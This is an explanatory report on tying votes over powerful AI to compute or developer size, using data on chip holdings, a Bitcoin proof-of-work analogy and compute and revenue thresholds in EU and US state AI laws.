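# Should control over powerful AI depend on compute or developer size? Effects on concentration and stability

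## What it means to tie a say over AI to compute or size

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, measured in operations, chips, electrical power or money. Training the most capable general-purpose models takes so much of it that only a handful of companies, the frontier developers, can do it, and most of the hardware is in one country. Some rules and proposals give a state, a company or a shareholder a larger say over powerful AI because it holds more compute, invests more or is bigger. The important questions are whether such rules leave power in fewer hands and whether they last when holdings change or a party sees an advantage in leaving. No known law or treaty allocates votes on AI by compute, so the evidence has to come from partial cases and from analogies in other fields.

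Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the compute. They have to vote on a safety rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that outside testers have not examined. Someone must first decide how many votes each developer gets.

| Developer | Share of compute (%) | Equal votes (%) | Proportional votes (%) | One vote each above 15% of compute (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
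| A | 40 | 25 | 40 | 33.3 |
| B | 30 | 25 | 30 | 33.3 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 20 | 33.3 |
| D | 10 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Under a proportional rule, votes rise in step with compute, use, investment or shares. A threshold rule gives holders a right or a duty once they pass a fixed size, and treats everyone above that size alike. With the threshold at 15 per cent, D has no vote, and C has the same vote as A with half the compute. If the threshold rises to 25 per cent, C also loses its vote, leaving A and B with half the votes each. A threshold rule can therefore leave votes more concentrated than compute, even though it gives equal votes to those who qualify.

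The four also need a pass mark, the share of votes a decision must reach. If a simple majority is enough, B, C and D can impose the testing rule on A under proportional votes, by 60 to 40. If the pass mark is 70 per cent, they cannot, because A can block the rule with its 40 per cent. The power to decide therefore depends on the pass mark as well as the share of votes.

The rules discussed here grant governance rights: votes, vetoes, seats, shares of control, and permissions that others lack. Size can also trigger duties. Some AI laws, for example, require developers above a certain level of training compute or revenue to report on their models. Both kinds of rule start by identifying the biggest developers, but rights make it more attractive to be big, whereas duties make it more burdensome. Licensing combines the two, because a developer must apply and, if it succeeds, gets a permission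 that its smaller rivals may never get.

### Whose compute is it?

The parties to such a scheme may be states, developers or shareholders, and the same data centre can count towards the votes of any of them. Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. By May 2026 a rival developer, Anthropic, had agreed to rent all of it, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns and uses the world's AI chips. The votes for Colossus 1 would go to SpaceX under a rule that counts ownership, to Anthropic under one that counts use, and to the United States under one that counts location. A rule based on equity would give them to whoever holds the stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors or data-centre builders share ownership of some of xAI's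 sites, so even equity can be hard to trace.

Location is a weak guide to what a government controls. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared where firms in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov write that neither kind of connection establishes government control on its own. A treaty that weighted votes by "American" or "Chinese" compute would therefore mostly count private property, which the state can regulate but does not run.

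### What can be measured, and how it misleads

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, stated in FLOP (floating-point operations), for example 10^26. It describes a model and is a poor measure of the strength of the company behind it. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference, which means running finished models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of its 2024 compute for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lead in training capacity also doesn't reliably produce a proportionate lead in models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the United States' 2026 advantage over China in compute for training at roughly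 16-fold, but its lead in the models themselves at only about six and a half months. The institute attributes part of China's catching up to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

Chip stock, or compute holdings, is a closer measure of what a holder can do. Epoch measures it in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100e. Some such conversion is necessary because chips differ in speed. Using Epoch's import data, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has about 18 per cent of AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of the computing power.

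Peak speed is a better measure of capacity for some uses than for others, though. Epoch AI calls the conversion most accurate for training, because running models (inference) depends more on memory. In the year to mid-2026, the world's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50 per cent of the 8-bit capacity and about 73 per cent of the agent capacity, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A company with mainly Blackwells would therefore want votes allocated by inference capacity, while one with older chips would not. The inference figure is also calculated rather than measured, and when Epoch checked it on a real model, one Blackwell system delivered about half the calculated throughput.

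Measures of compute also depend on which chips are counted. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

Electrical power looks attractive as a measure of size because large sites are hard to hide, but it can understate growth in computing power. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a bit over ninefold, while its computing power rose about 17-fold because newer chips do more with each watt. A whole data centre also draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a site's measured size depends on whether the figure covers the whole site or only the chips.

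Spending and revenue are easier to audit than compute, but they are only indirect measures of it. Companies publish their capital spending without saying how much goes to AI. Amazon spends the most of the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets), but Google owns the most compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that a large minority of Amazon's spending goes to things like warehouses. Revenue tracks compute even less closely. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If votes were allocated by revenue, its weight relative to a rival with flat sales would have more than tripled in those three months, regardless of how its compute had changed.

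### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about 25 per cent, the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

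Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share of new supply rose from 60–63 per cent a year in 2022–2024 to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to yearly figures that an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, took from Epoch.

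The Chinese figures are the least certain. The 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate, from April 2026, is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimated in November 2026 that renting supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress figures in ServerNews imply much less, about 1 million H100e out of 4.6 million in 2026. Negotiators who wanted to weight votes by compute would first have to settle on a figure, and a state would have reason to overstate its chips if it expected votes for them, or to hide them if it expected duties.

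Use by developers gives yet another ranking. These are Epoch's estimates for December 2025; the shares in the last column follow from its medians.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e, median) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
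| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only five developers, all American, though Epoch believes they had the most compute. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that Google DeepMind could be well ahead of OpenAI or behind Anthropic, which would be a problem if seats depended on the order. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for feeds and advertising, and other uses. A vote among the five would exclude all of those users.

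### Measuring concentration

Concentration is how far holdings or decision power lie with a few actors. The simplest measure is the largest share, 40 per cent in the example. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index takes in the others as well, by squaring each percentage share and adding up the squares:

H = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A single holder scores 10,000, and *n* equal holders score 10,000 divided by *n*. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal holders that would be just as concentrated, here about 3.3. The index can rise even when the largest share stays the same. If B took over D, for example, the largest share would still be 40 per cent but the index would rise to 3,600.

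The index can measure the concentration of votes as well as chips. In the example, it is 2,500 if every holder has an equal vote and 3,000 if votes are proportional to holdings, the same as for the holdings themselves. If only holders with more than 15 per cent get a vote, and each gets one, the index is 3,333. If the threshold is 25 per cent, it is 5,000.

With the real figures, the concentration score depends heavily on who counts as a holder. The five developers in the table score about 2,200, not far above the 2,000 that five equal holders would score. Companies that own compute score at least about 1,150, counting only the hyperscalers. Countries score about 5,300 or more, based on where the compute has gone since 2022. Votes allocated by compute would therefore be far more lopsided among states than among companies, even though the chips are the same.

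### Three tests of stability

An arrangement is stable if it lasts. It will last if no important party gains by leaving, none gains by racing or attacking, and the rules stay in force when the parties' holdings change.

A party will compare what it gains from the agreement with what it could do alone. Under equal votes, B, C and D can pass rules against A by three to one. If A can train its models just as well outside the agreement, it has a strong reason to leave and take 40 per cent of the compute with it. Under a proportional rule, D constantly loses votes, but it could still stay because it may have nowhere else to buy chips. Raising the share of votes needed to pass a rule keeps A in by giving it a veto, but A can then block any rule.

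Developers have more reason to race if compute also gives them votes. Under a proportional rule, D could double its compute and raise its share of the votes from 10 to about 18 per cent, in addition to whatever it gained from the chips themselves. With a threshold at 15 per cent, the incentive is strongest for developers just below it. D needs only about six more units, on a scale where the four began with 100, to go from no vote to a quarter of the votes. A developer could also gain from an attack on a rival. If B's data centres burned down, A would hold 40 of the remaining 70 units, which under the proportional rule would give it 57 per cent of the votes and let it pass anything by simple majority. With equal votes, A would have one vote in three, so it would gain less from the fire.

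The last test is the hardest to meet on current figures. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that two developers who together held 20 per cent of the world's compute, growing a third faster than the total, would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. If votes were fixed at today's holdings, they would soon bear little relation to developers' strength, and the fast-growing developers would resent them. Adjusting votes each year to match holdings would give those two developers control of the body without anyone having decided that they should have it.

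Governments can also change how much compute other countries can use. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule capping the compute that Chinese firms may rent, as ChinaTalk describes. If votes had been allocated by compute use, the rule would also have reduced China's votes. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a voting system that Washington could change by decree.

### The arguments for and against

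The first argument usually made for size-based rights is that an agreement without the strongest parties does little, and they will not join a body where the weak can outvote them. This is a good argument for giving A some protection, but a blocking share on a few vital questions would protect it as well as 40 per cent of every vote. A related argument is that a rule about training works only if the people who train models carry it out, and they know which tests are practical. That is a reason to include them in discussions, but it doesn't follow that they should decide. A third argument is that if the testing bill rises with compute, A pays 40 per cent of it, and under equal votes the other three can spend A's money. This argument is strong for budgets but much weaker for risks, because the harm from an accident does not fall on people in proportion to how many chips they own.

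Most people affected by AI hold almost no compute, which is an argument against such rights. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (about 82 per cent by location, according to Epoch's figures). Voting by compute would give nearly all of those countries almost no say. If companies cast the votes, most people in the United States and China would have almost none either.

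The other objection is that large developers could use their votes to gain more votes. In the example, A and B have 70 per cent of the proportional votes. They could pass a rule that only developers with at least a quarter of the compute may build new large data centres, perhaps sincerely believing that it improves safety. C and D would then fall behind, A and B would gain votes, and the next such rule would be easier to pass. This problem is more serious if the body decides who may buy chips or train the next model, which directly affects market share, than if it decides how to test models, which has little effect on it.

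*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), by Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, offers a standard for judging such outcomes. One of its criteria for good policy on very advanced AI is a degree of continuity, meaning that influence should not become far more concentrated than it is now, or change hands far more than it does now. Because the baseline is today's unequal distribution, the standard does not by itself require equal votes. It counts against a rule that lets A and B shut the others out, and also against a scheme that suddenly strips A of most of its influence. With holdings moving as fast as they did in 2024 and 2025, a rule that merely tracks compute could breach the standard without being amended.

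## Bitcoin: a system in which computing power is the vote

Bitcoin, a digital currency that has run since 2009, is the closest thing to a working system of voting by compute. Its accounts are kept in a shared ledger, copied across thousands of computers, rather than by a bank or company. The owners of specialised machines decide which payments enter the ledger and in what order, and each owner's influence is proportional to the computing power they run. These votes cover a much narrower subject than AI governance would, but the system has worked for long enough, with enough money at stake, to show who ends up with the votes and what limits them.

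### How computing power becomes a vote

A digital coin is easy to copy, so its owner could try to pay two people with the same one. Banks prevent this by keeping a central record. In *Bitcoin* (2008), Satoshi Nakamoto proposed that a network of computers instead agree on the order of payments by majority vote. If each internet address had one vote, anyone who acquired many addresses could outvote everyone else. Bitcoin therefore counts computing power, which is much harder to fake. Nakamoto described this system, called proof of work, as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote".

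It works as follows.

1. Users broadcast their payments. Miners, the people who compete to record them, collect new payments into a block, which also contains a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the block before it.
2. Each miner adds an arbitrary number to its block and computes the block's own hash, which looks random. The block counts only if the hash begins with a required number of zeros. Nobody knows a faster method than guessing, so a miner who makes 10 per cent of the guesses finds about 10 per cent of the blocks.
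3. The successful miner broadcasts the block. Other computers need only one calculation to check the work, and they also check that the payments are valid. Miners accept the block by building the next one on top of it, and this is how they vote.
4. If two miners find a block at about the same time, the ledger briefly has two branches. Miners work on the one they received first, then switch to whichever grows longer.
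5. The miner of each accepted block receives new coins and the users' fees. The software adjusts the difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines join.

A Bitcoin miner that doubles its machines roughly doubles its influence at once, and one that switches them off has none, because the system has no voter register or fixed seats. Votes therefore stay up to date, whereas they would fall out of date in an AI body that fixed them by one year's compute holdings.

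### What a majority can do

An attacker who wants to take back a payment must build a rival branch that omits it and is longer than the honest one. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power and *p* everyone else's. If *q* is smaller than *p*, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind has a (*q*/*p*)^*z* chance of ever catching up. Otherwise, the attacker is certain to catch up. Nakamoto calculated how many blocks a seller should wait for to keep the risk of losing a payment below 0.1 per cent. The seller should wait for 5 blocks, or less than an hour, if the attacker has 10 per cent of the power. This rises to 24 blocks at 30 per cent and 340 blocks, or more than two days, at 45 per cent. No wait is long enough if the attacker has a majority. Miners therefore earn in proportion to their computing power, but their power over the ledger increases sharply when their share reaches one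 half.

Whoever controls most of the computing power can reverse their own recent payments. They can also freeze any user's money by leaving that user's payments out of every block (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2018, *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*). But they can't create coins outside the rules or spend other people's coins, because ordinary users' computers check each block and reject invalid ones.

Nakamoto also thought that a miner with most of the computing power would have little reason to attack. It would already receive more new coins than everyone else combined, and an attack would undermine the value of its own wealth. This argument is reasonable for miners whose wealth depends on Bitcoin, but much weaker for a government that wants Bitcoin to fail.

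### Why small differences in cost produce large miners

The rules don't favour large miners, since doubling a miner's computing power only doubles the number of blocks it wins. But a simple model of the competition for blocks shows how votes can still become concentrated among a few miners.

Suppose holders compete for a prize worth *V*, such as a year's block rewards. Holder *i* buys an amount of compute *c*ᵢ at a cost of *k*ᵢ per unit, and *C* is the total that everyone buys. The holder's share of the prize, *s*ᵢ, is *c*ᵢ/*C*, so its profit is

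*V* *c*ᵢ/*C* − *k*ᵢ*c*ᵢ.

One more unit of compute raises the holder's share, but it also enlarges the total and so dilutes the units the holder already has. The net gain from that unit is (*V*/*C*)(1 − *s*ᵢ), which shrinks as the holder grows. The holder stops buying when the gain equals the cost of the unit:

(*V*/*C*)(1 − *s*ᵢ) = *k*ᵢ, which gives *s*ᵢ = 1 − *k*ᵢ*C*/*V*.

The shares of the *n* active holders must add up to 1. Adding the equations gives 1 = *n* − (*C*/*V*)(sum of *k*), and therefore

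*C* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(sum of *k*).

If three holders have unit costs of 1, 1.5 and 2 and the prize is 100, the unit costs add up to 4.5, so the total is 100 × 2/4.5, or about 44 units.

| Unit cost | Compute bought | Share of compute (%) | Spending | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.7 | 56 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 14.8 | 33 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 11 | 9.9 | 1.2 |

If their unit costs were equal, the three holders would each have a third of the computing power. With these unequal costs, the holder with the lowest unit cost has a majority, enough to control the ledger, although it spends only about a tenth more than the holder with the second-lowest. A fourth holder would stay out if its unit cost were 2.25 or higher, because even its first unit would lose money.

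A more valuable prize makes the race more expensive but does not change these shares. If *V* doubles, all three holders buy twice as much.

Arnosti and Weinberg use the same model with a prize of 1, and prove that it has only one equilibrium in which each miner picks a definite amount of computing power. They also show that if two miners both take part and one has costs 20 per cent lower than the other's, the cheaper one must have at least 20 per cent of the total computing power. A miner stays out if the percentages by which its cheaper rivals undercut it add up to 100 or more. For example, three rivals who are 20 per cent cheaper and five who are 10 per cent cheaper are together enough to exclude it. Electricity prices alone differ between regions by more than these margins, which is why Arnosti and Weinberg expect concentration to last.

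Economies of scale concentrate mining further. Arnosti and Weinberg represent them by making rewards proportional to compute raised to a power α slightly above 1. Every active miner must then have a share of at least 1 − 1/α, even if all miners have identical costs. If α is 1.1, at most 11 miners can be active. Large miners get bulk discounts on machines and cheaper cooling, so some such advantage is realistic. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019), a separate model of competition among miners, also finds that cheaper energy or better equipment can help one miner become dominant.

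The race model is heavily simplified. It assumes that miners buy once, at known and constant costs, to compete for a prize whose value doesn't depend on who wins it. If users lost confidence as one miner grew, the price of bitcoin might fall and make further growth less attractive. Arnosti and Weinberg mention this possibility but set it aside because they think speculation drives most price changes. The model is best read as showing the direction of the pressure on concentration, and it can't forecast how large the biggest miner will be.

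### Pools and the owners of machines

A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the network's computing power would find a block about once every two years. Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards. The pool's operator usually assembles the blocks, so it decides which payments to include and votes with the members' computing power.

The table gives the five largest pools' shares of about a week's blocks, from two 2026 copies of Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*.

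| Pool | Mid-May 2026 (%) | Early October 2026 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundry USA | 31.6 | 26.6 |
| AntPool | 15.3 | 21.0 |
| F2Pool | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| ViaBTC | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| SpiderPool | 10.7 | 7.0 |

Luck moves these weekly figures by a point or two, but it would not easily explain a gain as large as AntPool's. In both weeks, the top three pools together had a majority, but no two pools did. The same was true over a full year, when the three largest pools mined 58.1 per cent of blocks, according to *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a tracker from the mining-equipment vendor D-Central. The October shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,620, compared with about 2,200 for the five AI developers whose compute Epoch AI has estimated.

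These figures probably understate the concentration, because they rely on the name that each pool writes into its blocks. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) found that AntPool and several smaller pools were sending their members nearly identical blocks to work on. The smaller pools are probably passing on AntPool's work under their own names, although outsiders cannot prove it. Counting suspected partners together, b10c estimated that six producers made more than 95 per cent of all blocks. If AntPool and the smaller pools were still working together in October 2026, their combined share of that week's blocks would have been about 32 per cent, more than Foundry's. The index would then rise to about 2,150, and two operators would be enough for a majority instead of three.

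Mining was much less concentrated in May 2017, when the two largest pools had less than 30 per cent between them. Foundry mined its first blocks at the end of 2020 and was the largest pool about a year later. Chinese pools had dominated mining for more than a decade before Foundry's rise, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026). China banned mining in 2021, and by the last quarter of 2025 the United States had 37.8 per cent of the computing power, Russia 15.5 and China 14.1, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. The ledger kept working through these changes, and shares of the vote shifted without anyone having to renegotiate them.

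A pool is weaker than its share suggests, because its members can leave, and it would risk losing them if it used their power to attack Bitcoin. Ownership of the machines is harder to trace, since the ledger doesn't record it and owners often hide it. Arnosti and Weinberg cite a 2017 estimate that eleven large mining organisations controlled more than half of the world's mining power. Ownership is still concentrated, but forming a majority takes far more owners than pools.

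The threat to leave works only if members notice what the operator is doing. Bitcoin Magazine reported that in August 2026 the mining company Ocean told clients that some of them may have believed they were mining bitcoin while their computing power was going elsewhere. Ocean's team supported the rule change then in dispute, but its clients did not necessarily support it.

### Votes by coins held

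Some newer cryptocurrencies, such as Ethereum and Solana, use proof of stake instead. Participants lock up coins as collateral, and the software randomly picks one participant to add the next block. Each participant's chances are proportional to the coins they hold. The winner receives new coins, which raise its chances in the next draw. Critics therefore expected the rich to get steadily richer.

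Roşu and Saleh (2020), in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency*, show that this doesn't follow. Suppose ten investors hold one coin each and the reward is one coin. Each investor has a 10 per cent chance of winning, which would raise its share from 1/10 to 2/11, a gain of 9/110. It has a 90 per cent chance of losing, which would lower its share to 1/11, a loss of 1/110. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss cancel out. The same is true for an investor of any size, because a large investor wins more often but its share also falls by more when someone else wins. The best forecast of an investor's future share is therefore its present share, and mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

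A holder's actual share can still drift through luck. If the reward stays at one coin and nobody trades, the long-run variance of a share that starts at π is π(1 − π)/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of coins at the start. A holder who starts with 40 of 100 coins would end up with 40 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. For a holder who starts with 4 of 10 coins, the standard deviation would be about 15 points.

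How fast rewards grow matters more. Shares stay close to their starting values if there are many coins at the start and rewards grow more slowly than the total number of coins. If each reward is instead a fixed percentage of the total, Roşu and Saleh's proof implies that one investor would eventually hold practically all the coins. A holder who started with 40 per cent would have a 40 per cent chance of being that investor, so its *expected* share would stay at 40 per cent throughout.

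Trading doesn't alter the average result if investors care only about expected returns, eventually have to sell, and buy at a price that makes coins and safe assets equally profitable. A buyer of extra coins gains a better chance of rewards but loses as much through dilution. Everyone also pays the same price for a coin, so nobody has the cost advantage that drives the race for computing power. These are strong assumptions, and the model leaves out investors who would accumulate coins because they enjoy control for its own sake or could profit from it elsewhere.

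Even on these assumptions, voting by stake preserves inequality, because a holder who starts with 60 per cent of the stake can expect to keep 60 per cent. Roşu and Saleh also warn against using their result to support governance by stake in general. Ledger updates follow public rules that anyone can check, whereas a vote on a difficult question depends on knowledge that the largest coin holders may not have.

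### When users and miners disagreed

The protocol does not specify who may change Bitcoin's rules. Nakamoto wrote that miners "vote with their CPU power" and that this mechanism could enforce any needed rules. But users choose their own software, and a block that breaks that software's rules is worthless to them. In 2017, miners and users came into conflict over the rules.

Bitcoin's rules limited each block to about one megabyte, and the network was running out of room for payments. Many miners and companies wanted larger blocks, while many developers and users preferred SegWit, a change in how blocks store signatures that would also make more room. SegWit needed miners to signal support in 95 per cent of blocks over a two-week period, and for months support fell far short. Anyone who mined just over 5 per cent of the blocks could stop the change. On the October 2026 figures, five pools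 could each have done so alone.

Some users decided to go ahead without the miners' consent. From 1 August 2017, their software would reject every block that didn't signal for SegWit. This is a user-activated soft fork, in which users' computers impose new rules by rejecting blocks that break them, as Cryptoast's *BIP-110* explains. If enough exchanges and merchants joined, miners who carried on as before would earn coins few people would accept.

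Companies and miners with most of the computing power had meanwhile agreed on a compromise called SegWit2x, which promised SegWit first and a doubling of the block size later. Miners began enforcing support for SegWit in July, days before the users' deadline, and SegWit took effect in August. A group that wanted larger blocks left on 1 August to start its own currency, Bitcoin Cash. In November, the organisers of SegWit2x called off the block size increase because too few people supported it, although miners with most of the computing power had signalled in favour.

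Miners had both a threat and a bargain to respond to, so it is unclear who won the argument over SegWit. The cancelled doubling is better evidence that users limited the miners, since most of the computing power had favoured it. But the organisers gave up before a split, so nobody found out how many users would have refused the miners' version.

In August 2026, another group of users did go through with a split, over BIP-110, a proposal to restrict data unrelated to payments for about a year. They had set a lower threshold of 55 per cent because they considered the matter urgent and the rule was temporary, according to *bip110 monitor simulator* (2026). Only 51 of the last 2,016 blocks before the deadline (2.53 per cent) signalled support, according to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026). On 8 August, AntPool mined a block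 without the signal. Most of the network accepted it, but the supporters' computers rejected it and followed a separate branch.

That branch stopped after two blocks. The main one had grown by 134 blocks when Murch (2026), a contributor to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, wrote that the network had rejected the proposal. CVJ.CH's *Bitcoin-Spaltung durch BIP-110 friert nach zwei Blöcken ein* (2026) reports that the group that mined both blocks stopped on the second day. The supporters' mining difficulty was still set for the whole network's machines, and the software would not lower it until they completed a 2,016-block period. With so little computing power, they could have needed anywhere from under a year to decades to do so.

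Few users seem to have opposed the miners, so this was less of a victory over users than it looks. Cryptoast had earlier put the share of the network's computers running BIP-110 at only 2.4 per cent. The episode shows that a small minority can leave Bitcoin at any time but can't take a functioning currency with it, at least under the same rules. Inbitcoinwetrust's *BIP-110 Failed. Now Bitcoin's Rebels Want to Change Proof-of-Work* reports that some of the rebels have since proposed changing the proof of work itself to "fire the miners". If enough users followed them, existing mining machines would have no vote on the new branch. The miners' power therefore depends on users continuing to accept their kind of computing power as the one that counts.

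### What carries over to AI

The pressure towards concentration should carry over to AI, since developers also face different costs for electricity, chips and data centres. It could be stronger there, because the compute earns money whether or not it brings votes. Suppose each unit in the three-holder example also earns 0.5 from customers. The net costs fall from 1, 1.5 and 2 to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the shares change from 56, 33 and 11 per cent to 67, 33 and zero, because the lowest-cost holder's advantage is now larger relative to the remaining costs. This assumes that revenue per unit is the same for everyone and doesn't fall as capacity grows. If customers paid more than the full cost of compute, the model would set no limit on purchases. The supply of chips and the number of customers would then decide who had the votes, and a developer could win control of the body as a by-product of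 selling a popular service.

Those outside earnings also weaken Nakamoto's reason for expecting a majority to behave well. A bitcoin mining machine has almost no other use, so its owner loses money if the currency collapses. If an AI governance body collapsed, a developer would lose whatever protection the rules had given it, which might matter a great deal. But it would keep its data centres and customers, and its chips would be worth about as much as before. Even some mining companies are already turning to AI data centres because they expect higher profits, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hashrate Remains Concentrated As US, Russia, And China Hold 65% Share* (2026).

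Bitcoin's way of counting votes doesn't transfer to AI either. Anyone can check that a miner did the work with one calculation, without knowing where the machines are or who owns them. An outside body would have to estimate each party's AI compute from sales, inspections and declarations, with the wide margins of error that Epoch AI's figures already have. Rented data centres would raise the same problem as mining pools, since the company that controls the machines from day to day may not want what their owner wants.

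The biggest difference between Bitcoin and AI is in the power to leave. Miners in 2017 had to care what users thought because users could refuse their coins. AI developers also depend on customers, and a large customer may be able to change a developer's mind. But people who have never been customers can still lose a job to an AI system or be harmed in an accident it causes. Refusing to use the system would not protect them or put much pressure on its developer. If votes on AI followed compute, these people would need some formal power over the majority, such as a veto or a right to go to court, in place of the ability to leave that Bitcoin's users have.

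## Compute and revenue thresholds in AI laws

In AI law, more computing power mostly brings more duties, not more votes as it does in Bitcoin. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws that single out developers by training compute, and the three American states also set revenue thresholds. These laws are the closest thing in force to size-based rules for AI, so they show how well such thresholds work, but they are only indirect evidence about what would happen if size brought control.

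### What each threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones. Article 51(2) presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the authorities within two weeks (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The developer must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group. The EU can also designate smaller models directly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

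California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they handle catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

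New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds as California's law. It originally used a compute-based test to identify large developers, but an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and lowered the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of who owns it and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

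Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires anything similar (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

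| Law | Compute line | Revenue line for the heaviest duties | Distinctive feature | Largest fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Authorities can designate smaller models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | First of the three state laws | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | Ownership statement and share of costs | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
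| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) |

The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. To avoid the laws, a company would have to give up its customers in all three states, and moving its headquarters to Texas would not be enough.

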